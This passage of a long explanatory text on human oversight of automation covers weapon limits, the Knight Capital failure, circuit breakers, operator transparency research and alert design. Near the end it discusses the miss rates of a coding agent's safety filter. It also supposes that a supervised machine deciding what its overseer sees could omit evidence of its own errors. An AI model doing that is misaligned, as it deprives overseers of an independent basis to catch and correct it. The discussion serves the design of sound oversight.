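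A simple model shows how much they help. Suppose that a recent observation found no civilian vehicles in the area, and that they arrive at random at an average rate *r* per square kilometre per hour. The chance that at least one arrives in an area *A* during a time *T* is

1 − e^(−*rAT*)

If *r* is 0.01, a weapon that searches one square kilometre for 15 minutes has a 0.25 per cent chance of encountering a civilian vehicle. For a weapon that searches ten square kilometres for six hours, the chance is 45 per cent.

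The relevant time, however, starts at the last observation, not at the launch. If the soldier relies on a drone picture that is three hours old at launch, the scene will have had 3.25 hours to change by the end of the 15-minute search, and the chance rises to 3.2 per cent, about 13 times as high. A directive should therefore limit the age of the information as well as the flight time.

The model's weakest assumption is that vehicles arrive at random. If shelling starts in a nearby town, families may flee at night on tractors along the same road. The rule about sending the weapon over farmland at night would then direct it towards civilians. An enemy who learns the rule can also exploit it, for example by moving tanks only near building sites. Limits on place and time keep a forecast reliable only while the conditions behind it hold, and in a war those conditions can change suddenly.

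How quickly the target can change also matters. A tank will probably still be a military target in 15 minutes, but a soldier can surrender in a second. Setting limits in advance therefore works fairly well for brief attacks on military equipment in a place that someone has just observed, but badly for attacks on people and for weapons that wait for hours. In those cases, people should use the weapon only if a supervisor can call it off.

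### Knight Capital

Limits on quantity depend much less on forecasts, as a failure on the American stock market shows. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, one of the country's largest stockbrokers, flooded the market with unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained the causes in an October 2013 order.

Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to the exchanges in smaller pieces. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg kept sending orders until a counter showed that the customer had received enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 it installed a new function that reused the software switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight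 servers, and nobody checked the work.

| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 | An internal system sends staff emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| By 9:30 | 97 of these emails have arrived |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and customers' orders activate Power Peg on the eighth server |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the other seven servers, which makes those run Power Peg too |
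| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

By then the program had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in others. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to prevent the loss, but the company had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, staff tried to repair the software while it was still sending orders. Knight had no adequate written procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

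An automatic comparison of the orders entering and leaving SMARS would have revealed the fault almost at once, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no such check. Knight also had a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Staff were supposed to watch the account on a screen, but the screen did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

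Connecting the account's limit to an automatic stop would have prevented most of Knight's loss. Its positions reached $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of its positions, so it would have lost about $140,000 on a $2 million position. Even if the automatic stop had taken ten seconds, the loss would have been about $1.7 million.

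A limit on financial exposure could work even if nobody at Knight foresaw that Power Peg would start running again. Limits on which stocks or exchanges it could trade would not have helped, because the program was trading ordinary stocks in the usual places. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to have automatic controls on their financial exposure.

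### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges apply the same idea to the whole market with *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. American exchanges introduced the first ones after the crash of October 1987. Trading in all American shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The two shorter halts do not apply near the end of the day. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the 7 per cent limit halted trading four times.

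Under a separate rule for individual shares, the exchanges calculate a band around a share's average price over the last five minutes, typically 5 per cent either way for a large company, and do not allow trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for at least five minutes. The pause gives people time to find out what is going on, which they would not have in a crash lasting half a second.

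A much shorter pause can also help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. That was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem, but American regulators found in their joint report that selling pressure eased during the pause, more buyers appeared, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

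A badly chosen limit can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after prices fell 5 per cent and ended it for the day after they fell 7 per cent. Prices reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. Many observers blamed investors who had rushed to sell before the next halt, which they had a strong reason to do because the two limits were so close together.

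Circuit breakers also respond only to prices, so they cannot replace a limit inside each firm. Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading in 75 stocks whose prices moved by over 5 per cent, but the overall market did not crash. Only Knight could have compared its trades with its customers' orders.

### Where the UN negotiations stand

States are still arguing about whether international law should require such limits for weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. In September 2026, after three years of work, its expert group agreed on a non-binding text that could be the basis for a treaty.

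According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text from the UN talks affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions weapon design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

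The loss of predictability matters most for limits set in advance, because commanders can set sensible limits only on a weapon whose behaviour they can predict. In its comments on the draft, the ICRC (2026) supported a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It linked this ban to the predictability requirement that the group later removed.

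States also interpret the remaining wording on human control differently. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye states that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a state could rely entirely on limits it set before launch, as Wood proposes. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States had wanted flexibility about how people exercise judgment, a position consistent with its 2012 directive.

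By September, 76 states had called for negotiations on a binding treaty. In October, 163 states backed a resolution to that effect in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority to pass. The United States and Russia argue that existing law suffices, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of a binding result at the convention's review conference in November.

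The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible.

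The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that people design or use to target human beings directly. It would allow the rest to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, which are military whatever anyone is doing with them (ICRC, 2026). These weapons could not attack a school occupied by soldiers, because the school is a military objective only while soldiers are using it. This restriction fits what people can foresee before a launch better than a general requirement of human control does.

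## Choosing what to show the operator

Limits set in advance matter most when nobody can react in time or reach the machine, but many operators can still approve a plan, correct it or stop the machine. The designer has to decide what they need to see to do this well. The transparency trade-off is the idea that everything on the display also takes some of their attention. Researchers have proposed several models of what a display should contain and have run experiments to test whether the extra information overloads people.

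### Three models

Researchers have most often tested the *situation awareness-based agent transparency model*, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. An agent here is a machine or program that pursues goals with some independence. The model lists what an agent should show to support each of the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating). Level 1 is the agent's current state, goal and proposed action. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is the outcome it expects and how uncertain that outcome is.

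Suppose one operator supervises several drones searching for a missing hiker, and drone 3 proposes a route to the north shore of a lake. The display could show the following.

| Level | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| 1. State and plan | Drone 3, battery 62 per cent, speed 50 km/h. Goal: search the north shore for 20 minutes. Proposed route: 12 km, east of the ridge. |
| 2. Reasoning | The direct route is 9 km but crosses the ridge, where the wind is 60 km/h and the drone's limit is 45. Drone 1 is nearer but has no thermal camera. |
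| 3. Outcome and uncertainty | Arrival in 14 to 17 minutes. Battery on return between 13 and 25 per cent; the required reserve is 15. The wind report is 50 minutes old, and the wind may have dropped. |

An operator who sees only level 1 may wonder why the drone is making a detour and order it straight over the ridge. Level 2 prevents this mistake and lets the operator correct the plan when they know something the drone does not. If the hiker's family has just mentioned a bright orange tent, for example, an ordinary camera may be enough and the nearer drone can go. Level 3 shows that the drone could come back with less than the required reserve and that its route depends on an old wind report. The operator may want a new wind reading before approving the route.

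The three messages contain 89 words, which take about 22 seconds to read at four words a second. If the drones send a proposal every 20 seconds, the operator will fall further behind with each one. Levels 1 and 3 alone take about 15 seconds. Chen and colleagues do not think a display always needs all three levels, and they suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result. But an operator who never sees the reasons cannot notice when one of them is wrong.

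Graphics can reduce how much the operator has to read. Chen and colleagues collect several display designs for unmanned vehicles. A dashed line on the map marks a proposed route and becomes solid once the operator confirms it. Vehicles that would arrive sooner appear larger, and those with unsuitable equipment appear fainter. Drone 1 in the example would be large but faint, so the operator could see at a glance why the program had passed it over. But another design packs five kinds of information about risk and trust into a single icon, and Chen and colleagues warn that the icon has too many combinations to remember, some of them almost identical.

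Uncertainty is particularly hard to display because people misjudge probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, although it makes failures five times rarer. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare numbers. They also advise designers of military displays to state the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people take bigger risks to avoid a loss. That advice is questionable when an operator is choosing between two fairly safe plans, because stating the chance of success makes the difference between them look small. The drone's display could avoid the problem by showing the expected range of battery levels beside a line marking the reserve.

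In 2013, Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposed a broader model of human-robot transparency. It covers what the robot shows people about itself and what information it has about them. It also covers which tasks belong to the person, which to the machine and which to both, as Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) explain in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. Under this model, the drone's display would also show whether the drone will turn back by itself when its battery runs low or whether the operator must recall it. Without this information, an operator can make the same mistake as the drivers on Volvo's test track, even with a perfect view of the machine's speed, route and sensor readings.

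A third model, by Matthew Johnson and colleagues (2014), requires *observability*, *predictability* and *directability*. The operator should be able to see what the machine is doing, predict it well enough to plan around it, and redirect it. Directability is the useful addition because it concerns controls as well as information. An operator who can see that the drone's plan requires a thermal camera, but cannot remove that requirement, understands the plan better without having more control over it.

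A designer can use all three models because they serve different purposes. The level model helps the designer decide what to put on the screen, Lyons's adds who is responsible for what, and Johnson's helps the designer check whether the operator can act on the information. But almost all the experimental evidence is about the level model.

### What 17 experiments found

The most useful overview is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). Its authors searched papers from 2000 to the beginning of 2021 for experiments in safety-critical fields that compared more and less transparent machines, and kept 17 of 1,575. Eight of the 17 used the level model, one used Lyons's model, and none tested Johnson's. More than half were about military tasks, mainly with drones and robots that support ground troops.

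Van de Merwe and colleagues sort the experiments by what the operator had to do.

| Operator's task | Experiments | What happened when the machine showed more |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the machine's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions and no change in workload, but mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise the machine and step in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better performance, with workload usually the same or lower |
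| Monitor the machine without stepping in | 6 | No clear pattern, and hardly any data on performance |

Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement and the rest found no effect. Only two found a higher workload. In one, people's glances at the display lasted longer when it contained more symbols. In the other, participants rated their workload higher on a questionnaire, mainly for physical effort, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

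In these results, showing the operator more information does not always make the work harder. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, a study of robots that talk to drivers. Additional information takes effort to process, but it can also save the effort of guessing. If the car tells the driver why the traffic ahead is behaving oddly, the driver no longer has to work it out. Workload rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

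The review is weaker evidence that transparency has no drawbacks. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and small experiments easily miss a real drawback. An experiment in which ten people each try two displays has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in workload only if about five people in six would find the same display more demanding. It would usually miss a difference that affected fewer people or affected them less consistently.

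Twelve of the 17 experiments also used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local residents. Only four used experts, and two of those counted ordinary drivers as experts on driving. Students may benefit from an explanation of something a professional already knows, but they may also struggle with a display that a professional would read easily. It is therefore hard to say which way this biases the results.

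Better scores can also hide a problem. In one of the experiments, airline pilots working on the ground received a program's recommendations about where to divert aircraft, and they checked the recommendations less when the program explained more. This is a gain if the explanations gave the pilots information they would otherwise have looked up. But if the explanations merely sounded convincing, the pilots gave up an independent check, and the number of checks alone cannot show which happened.

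### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) report one of the clearest successes in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended two plans, a first choice and an alternative. The students completed eight missions with level 1 alone, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

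In three of every eight missions, the program's recommendation was wrong because of something outside its calculations, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Anyone who always accepted the first choice would therefore have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. The students did best with all three levels, accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones more reliably. Their workload and response time did not increase.

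The students also trusted the program more when it showed them more. Higher trust isn't an improvement in itself, because the program was wrong equally often at every level of transparency. Chen and colleagues had said in 2014 that transparency should lower people's trust in an unreliable machine. The better result is that the students turned down more of the bad plans.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that Stowers and colleagues later repeated the experiment, separating uncertainty from the other level 3 information. Students again did best with the fullest display and reported no higher workload, but this time they took longer to respond. Stowers and colleagues also put most of the information in a separate area below the map, whereas Mercado and colleagues had shown much of it on the map by altering the appearance of the vehicles. The delay may therefore come from looking back and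 forth as much as from the amount of information.

A third experiment found a clearer drawback. Helldin and colleagues (2014) showed people how accurate and how certain an automatic target classifier's sensors were. People classified more targets correctly, but they decided more slowly and their workload rose. An operator with a minute to spare should accept the slower decisions and higher workload for the sake of accuracy, but may not be able to with only five seconds.

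All three results come from situations where people had good reason to check the machine. Given Endsley's automation conundrum, they would probably read the program's reasons less carefully if it were wrong once in a thousand missions instead of three times in eight.

### Watching a nuclear plant and its automation

Skraaning and Jamieson, who had argued that laboratory tasks are a poor guide to complex work, tested transparency on licensed nuclear operators in a simulated control room. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the three experiments in some detail.

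In the first two experiments, operators ran the plant with automatic systems that controlled individual components. The more transparent displays showed the automation's activity beside the pumps, valves or other equipment it controlled, and there were further displays for examining particular controllers and programs. In the second experiment, a voice also announced what the automation was doing. With more transparency, operators found the task less complex, noticed more deviations in the process, responded faster to disturbances and achieved more of their goals.

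The operators rated their situation awareness higher only when the spoken messages both identified the failed equipment and gave the cause of the failure. This favours the second level of the model, but people who rate their own awareness may be rating their confidence instead. In another experiment in the review, participants did better on questions about the situation but did not rate their awareness higher.

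The third experiment used a different kind of automation, an agent that started up the whole plant from cold while the operators watched and intervened if it was interrupted. Without transparency, operators had to infer what the agent was doing from readings such as temperatures and pressures. When transparency was added, two extra displays listed the agent's past, current and upcoming actions, the stage it had reached and any alerts.

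These displays did not improve situation awareness or performance, and operators reported the same workload with or without them. With the displays, however, operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its condition less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant, and that operators had too little capacity to monitor both it and the agent. This is a serious failure, because operators watch the agent to keep the plant safe. A designer who only asked operators about their workload would miss it.

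The experiments do not show that information should always appear beside the equipment rather than on a separate screen, because they changed other things along with its placement. Between the second and third experiments, the automation changed from many small controllers to one agent, and the operators went from running the plant to watching it. The component-level version also had some separate displays. A cleaner test would show the agent's actions to one group on the plant diagram and to another on a separate screen, with everything else the same.

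### Understanding a model but missing its mistakes

The strongest evidence against showing operators more comes from a price-estimation task that involved no moving machine. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Everybody saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula behind the predictions, which added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. The researchers also varied whether the model used two or eight facts about each apartment.

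People who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions about as closely as people who saw an eight-factor model without its formula followed theirs, and both groups would have done better by accepting the predictions outright.

The important test used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1.05 million for the bathrooms, without adjusting for how odd it is to have three of them with one bedroom. People who had seen the formula corrected the inflated price less than people who had not. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. But people who saw the formula also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

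Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then varied the procedure to find out why.

| Experiment | People | Procedure | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the large error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, closer to the American average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No difference found |
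| 4 | 800 | Half the people received a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The researchers' explanation is that people who were busy with the numbers in the formula overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, since one sentence pointing out the combination removed most of the harm. Another possible explanation comes from the first two experiments, where people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own. Those who knew the formula might have accurately guessed a bad price and then stuck to it. The fourth experiment weakens this explanation because it left out the guessing step, and the harm still appeared when there was no warning. Nobody measured overload directly, so it remains an inference from what people overlooked.

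The result matters when judging whether an operator understands a machine well enough to be responsible for it. The people shown the two-factor formula would have scored highest on a test of how the model works, but they were worse at noticing a case it handled badly, which is usually the operator's job.

### Why the results differ

The kind of information shown probably explains why the students caught more errors and the house-hunters caught fewer. Mercado and colleagues' display gave reasons for a particular plan, which the students could compare with what they knew about the commander's intentions. The apartment formula was the same every time, so people had to notice anything unusual about an apartment for themselves while looking at a column of numbers. Once the researchers pointed out the unusual feature, the formula did little or no further harm. Neither experiment was designed to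 test this explanation, but it fits both.

It also suggests that the drone's display should tell the operator when, for example, the wind on the ridge is above the limit or the fog is thicker than any the drone has flown in. This would help the operator more than a list of the factors the drone always considers and their weights, which would resemble the apartment formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to recognise unusual cases and warn about them. That would help with known kinds of unusual case, but the model could not warn about those it failed to recognise.

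Relevant information can also do harm if people cannot tell what it means. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants guided a convoy with help from a program called RoboLeader. For one group, the program only recommended a change of route. For a second group it also gave a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and for a third it gave both the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour. Adding the reason made people less likely to accept bad advice uncritically and improved their choice of route, without raising their workload. The benefit disappeared when the program also showed the age of the report.

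Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that people did not know how to interpret the extra number. This is more likely than an overloaded working memory, since there was only one extra number to remember. Fog reported an hour ago may have since lifted or thickened. The drone's message in the example therefore says that the wind may have dropped, instead of giving only the age of the report. The people who performed worse in this experiment also reported more trust in the program, so a designer who chose the display that users trusted most would have chosen badly.

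In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants already had information about both routes. The program's reasons hurt people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. An explanation adds little when an operator already has the facts, and it can lead a complacent operator to skip checking them.

The position of the information probably matters too. The nuclear experiments and the slower responses in Stowers and colleagues' study both suggest this, although other things also changed in each. An operator can take in a display and the thing it describes with one look if they are next to each other, but with a separate display, the operator has to choose between watching the machine and watching its effects on the world.

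Time pressure explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Participants in the apartment study were paid a fixed amount and may have wanted to finish quickly, but they could have thought for another minute without any consequence for the apartment, and they still missed the error. More time will not necessarily help operators if the display directs their attention to the wrong thing. Time pressure does, however, limit how much even a good display can contain. The full drone message is harmless if proposals arrive every five minutes, but operators cannot read it properly if a new proposal arrives every 20 seconds.

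### When the trade-off holds

More transparency can increase an operator's workload or worsen decisions, but it does not always do so. These effects are most likely when the information describes how the machine works in general, when its meaning is unclear, or when the operator must look away from the process to read it. They also occur, however good the display, when reading takes longer than the time available. More information can improve decisions with little or no added workload if it bears on a decision the operator is about to make, replaces something the operator would otherwise have to find out, and appears where the operator is already looking. The evidence for this is strongest for operators who choose among a machine's proposals and weakest for those who only watch.

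For each item on a display, the designer can ask what the operator would do differently after seeing it. The battery reserve passes this test because an operator who sees that the drone may use it up can shorten the search. The drone's exact speed probably fails, since the operator can already get what they need from the arrival time. An item that fails may still help an engineer looking for a fault or an investigator after a crash, and the system can record it without displaying it during the flight.

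Van de Merwe and colleagues deliberately limited their review to seeing-into transparency, and the participants in the experiments above all sat at a screen to assess a machine. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much information an artificial hand should provide to its wearer, who does not have the task of assessing it.

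## Choosing when and how the operator is told

Even a good display helps only if the operator looks at it at the right moment, so the designer also has to decide when to interrupt the operator and whether to use an alarm, a question or a push on the steering wheel.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a program settles 10,000 insurance claims a day and gets 10 of them wrong. A detector catches 95 per cent of the wrong decisions but also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones, so it raises about 500 false alerts a day and nine or ten real ones. Under 2 per cent of the alerts are real, and an operator who spends 30 seconds on each needs over four hours to get through them.

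If the detector flagged only 0.5 per cent of the correct decisions, there would be about 59 alerts, 16 per cent of them real, and the operator would need half an hour to check them. A typical detector gives each decision a score for how suspicious it looks and raises an alert above some threshold. A stricter threshold removes many false alerts, but it usually also removes the alerts for wrong decisions that look only slightly suspicious. The last column below shows the figures if the stricter detector catches 80 per cent of the errors.

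| Per day | Original detector | Fewer false flags, same catch rate | Fewer false flags, 80 per cent caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| False alerts | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that are real | under 2% | 16% | 14% |
| Operator's time | 4 h 15 min | 30 min | 29 min |
| Errors without an alert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The stricter threshold saves almost four hours a day but lets three more errors through every two days. An insurer might accept that because it can correct a claim later, but a hospital checking doses of a dangerous drug probably should not. Uber accepted a similar trade-off when it made its test car in Tempe briefly delay its response to hazards to avoid false alarms.

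The table's figures are for an operator who takes every alert seriously, but people who receive mostly false alerts start to ignore them, which researchers call *alarm fatigue*. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. The insurance operator might therefore catch more errors with the less sensitive detector. If the operator tires of 500 alerts a day and properly checks only 60 per cent of them, they catch about 5.7 of the ten errors, compared with 7.2 if they get 58 alerts and properly check 90 per cent.

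Improving the program makes alerts about its errors less believable, which is another instance of Endsley's automation conundrum. If the program gets only one claim a day wrong, the original detector still raises 500 false alerts a day, and about one alert in 530 is real.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how reducing false alarms can mean missing more dangerous actions. Claude Code is a program that writes and runs software for its user, and a filter blocks some of its actions. The filter's quick first stage flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions. Together, the two stages flagged 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of dangerous ones. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, adding the second stage would reduce flags from about 860 to 48 and increase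 misses from under one to nearly two.

Anthropic had only 52 real examples of dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The examples came from sessions in which somebody had refused the action or flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

### Graded alerts

A designer can make the choice between thresholds matter less by showing how likely or how serious each problem is. In the insurance example, the 58 most suspicious decisions could appear as urgent alerts and the other 451 in a list for the operator to skim. At five seconds per entry, the list would take 38 minutes. Including the alerts, the operator would need a little over an hour instead of more than four.

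In 1988, Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested graded alerts with participants who tracked a moving target while monitoring numbers. The alerts indicated how likely it was that the numbers contained a signal. They helped participants divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

Grading is only a partial remedy, because the skimmed list has one real error in about 300 entries. An operator will probably stop reading it within weeks, which has the same effect as using the strict threshold alone. Grades are more useful if they also reflect the consequences of ignoring an alert. For example, a 2 per cent chance of deleting a customer database deserves an interruption more than a 50 per cent chance of misspelling a file name.

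The grade can also determine what the system does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a coding tool whose administrators can choose to allow an action, warn about it, demand a further check or forbid it. Only the warning and the further check need the user's attention at the time.

### A display that adapts to its operator

An operator who trusts the machine blindly may need more information than one who is struggling to keep up, so the same display may not suit both. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, tried to solve this with adaptive transparency. Their system estimates the operator's trust and workload from behaviour, then chooses how much to show.

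They tested it in an online game in which people searched 15 buildings per mission for gunmen. Before each building, a robot recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70 per cent of the time, which the participants did not know. There were three displays:

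- the sparse one gave the robot's finding and its recommendation;
- the middle one added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had measured;
- the full one also showed seven thermal images from inside the building.

With these numbers, following the robot blindly is a mistake. When it recommends light armour, there is still a 30 per cent chance of gunmen, so following its advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 in heavy armour. Somebody who knew the robot's accuracy but had no other evidence should have worn heavy armour every time. The thermal images are valuable because people can use them to judge for themselves when light armour is safe.

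The model is a *partially observable Markov decision process* in which trust and workload are hidden states, each either high or low. The only observations are whether the person follows the recommendation and how long they take to decide. Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to estimate how each state changes from one building to the next, depending on the display, the recommendation and whether the robot's previous recommendation was right.

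For example, the model starts with an 87 per cent probability that a new participant's trust is high. People with high trust follow the recommendation 98 per cent of the time, and people with low trust almost never do. If a participant rejects the first recommendation, the probability of high trust falls to about 13 per cent, ignoring any change in trust at that building. Decisions made in less than about 1.2 seconds suggest low workload.

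The system then picks the display with the highest expected reward over the coming buildings. For each building, the reward is

−[*ζ* × seconds lost through the choice of armour + (1 − *ζ*) × seconds spent deciding]

The designer sets the weight *ζ* (zeta) between 0 and 1. With *ζ* at 0.5, the system never showed the thermal images, because people took too long to look at them. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed the images to people who very probably trusted the robot and might otherwise have followed bad advice.

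Two further experiments, with 197 people in the analysis, compared the adaptive displays with fixed ones. People made the best choices with the full display but took the longest. The adaptive displays came between the full and sparse ones in both quality of choices and speed. With *ζ* at 0.91, people chose better but more slowly than with the fixed middle display.

Adapting the display therefore gave the designer more ways to balance speed against accuracy, but it did not remove the trade-off. A system that switched between the full and sparse displays at random would probably also have produced speed and accuracy between those of the two displays. Akash and colleagues did not test such a system, so their results do not show that estimating trust helped. "Trust" in their model also means little more than following the recommendation. Decision time is a doubtful sign of workload, because a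 long decision may mean only that the person was looking at seven pictures.

More recently, researchers have tried to measure the operator's state directly. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of work on detecting fatigue, workload, stress and mind wandering from brain activity, heartbeat, skin and eye movements. These signals arrive continuously, and recording them does not interrupt the operator as a questionnaire would. However, researchers typically analyse brain waves in windows of about 30 seconds, and sometimes as short as 3. That is fast enough to detect a controller tiring over an hour but often too slow for a driver in an emergency.

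Idesis and colleagues found little work on such displays in air traffic control, driving or military operations, where a mistake can be disastrous. Even with better sensors, a high workload reading would not show whether the operator is working on the right thing. The captain of China Airlines Flight 006 was busy with a failed engine, and a display that hid secondary information from busy pilots might have hidden how close the autopilot was to its limit.

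### Who decides what the overseer sees

A machine that chooses what its overseer sees can influence whether the overseer objects. If the machine is wrong, it may rate the evidence of its mistake as unimportant and leave it out. In the search game with *ζ* at 0.5, the system withheld the images most useful for catching the robot's errors, and the participants had no influence over the weight that led to this.

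*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that oversight requires, among other things, an independent basis for judgement. Operators have no such basis if the machine they are supervising controls the only display.

But even a fixed display leaves something out, and one that tries to show everything can bury the important item. The objection is therefore strongest when the supervised machine itself selects what to show and the operator cannot notice or undo the selection. A designer can have a separate program make the selection, let it move information into the background without making it unavailable, and always show faults and irreversible actions. The system should also record what was on the screen, so that an investigator can later check what the operator could have seen.

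*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen for approving software agents' actions that follows some of these principles. A separate monitor records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account of it. The screen summarises the consequences of the next action, links the summary to the recorded events behind it, and marks any gaps in the evidence. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that people have to trust the summary, and that a confident but wrong one could mislead them. They have not yet tested whether people would notice that a summary was wrong.

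### Feeling the machine through the steering wheel

Alerts and displays compete for the operator's eyes and ears, but a driver's hands are already on the steering wheel. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the car steer together, and the driver feels through the wheel where the car wants to go. In its simplest form, the car applies a torque proportional to the gap between its intended path and the actual one:

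torque = *K* × gap

Suppose *K* is 2 newton-metres per metre. If the car is half a metre to the right of the path the automation would take, the wheel pulls left with 1 newton-metre. The pull fades as the car returns to the path, and the driver can overcome it by pushing harder. The driver can feel a correction growing, which Norman's imaginary co-pilot would have had to mention.

The designer has to choose *K* carefully. The just-noticeable differences in the earlier steering example correspond to a gap of 15 centimetres on the sloping road and 45 centimetres in the bend. Doubling *K* halves these distances, but it also doubles the force a driver needs to steer around a pothole that the car has not detected. Whatever the value of *K*, the driver can feel the wheel pulling left but cannot tell from the pull whether the car has detected a cyclist or misread a shadow.

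The alternative is *traded control*, in which either the car or the driver steers. In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car gave up all steering authority when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque. Traded control makes it clear who is steering, as long as the driver notices the switch. But while the car steers, drivers with their hands in their laps feel nothing through the wheel, and they may have to take over without knowing the car's planned path.

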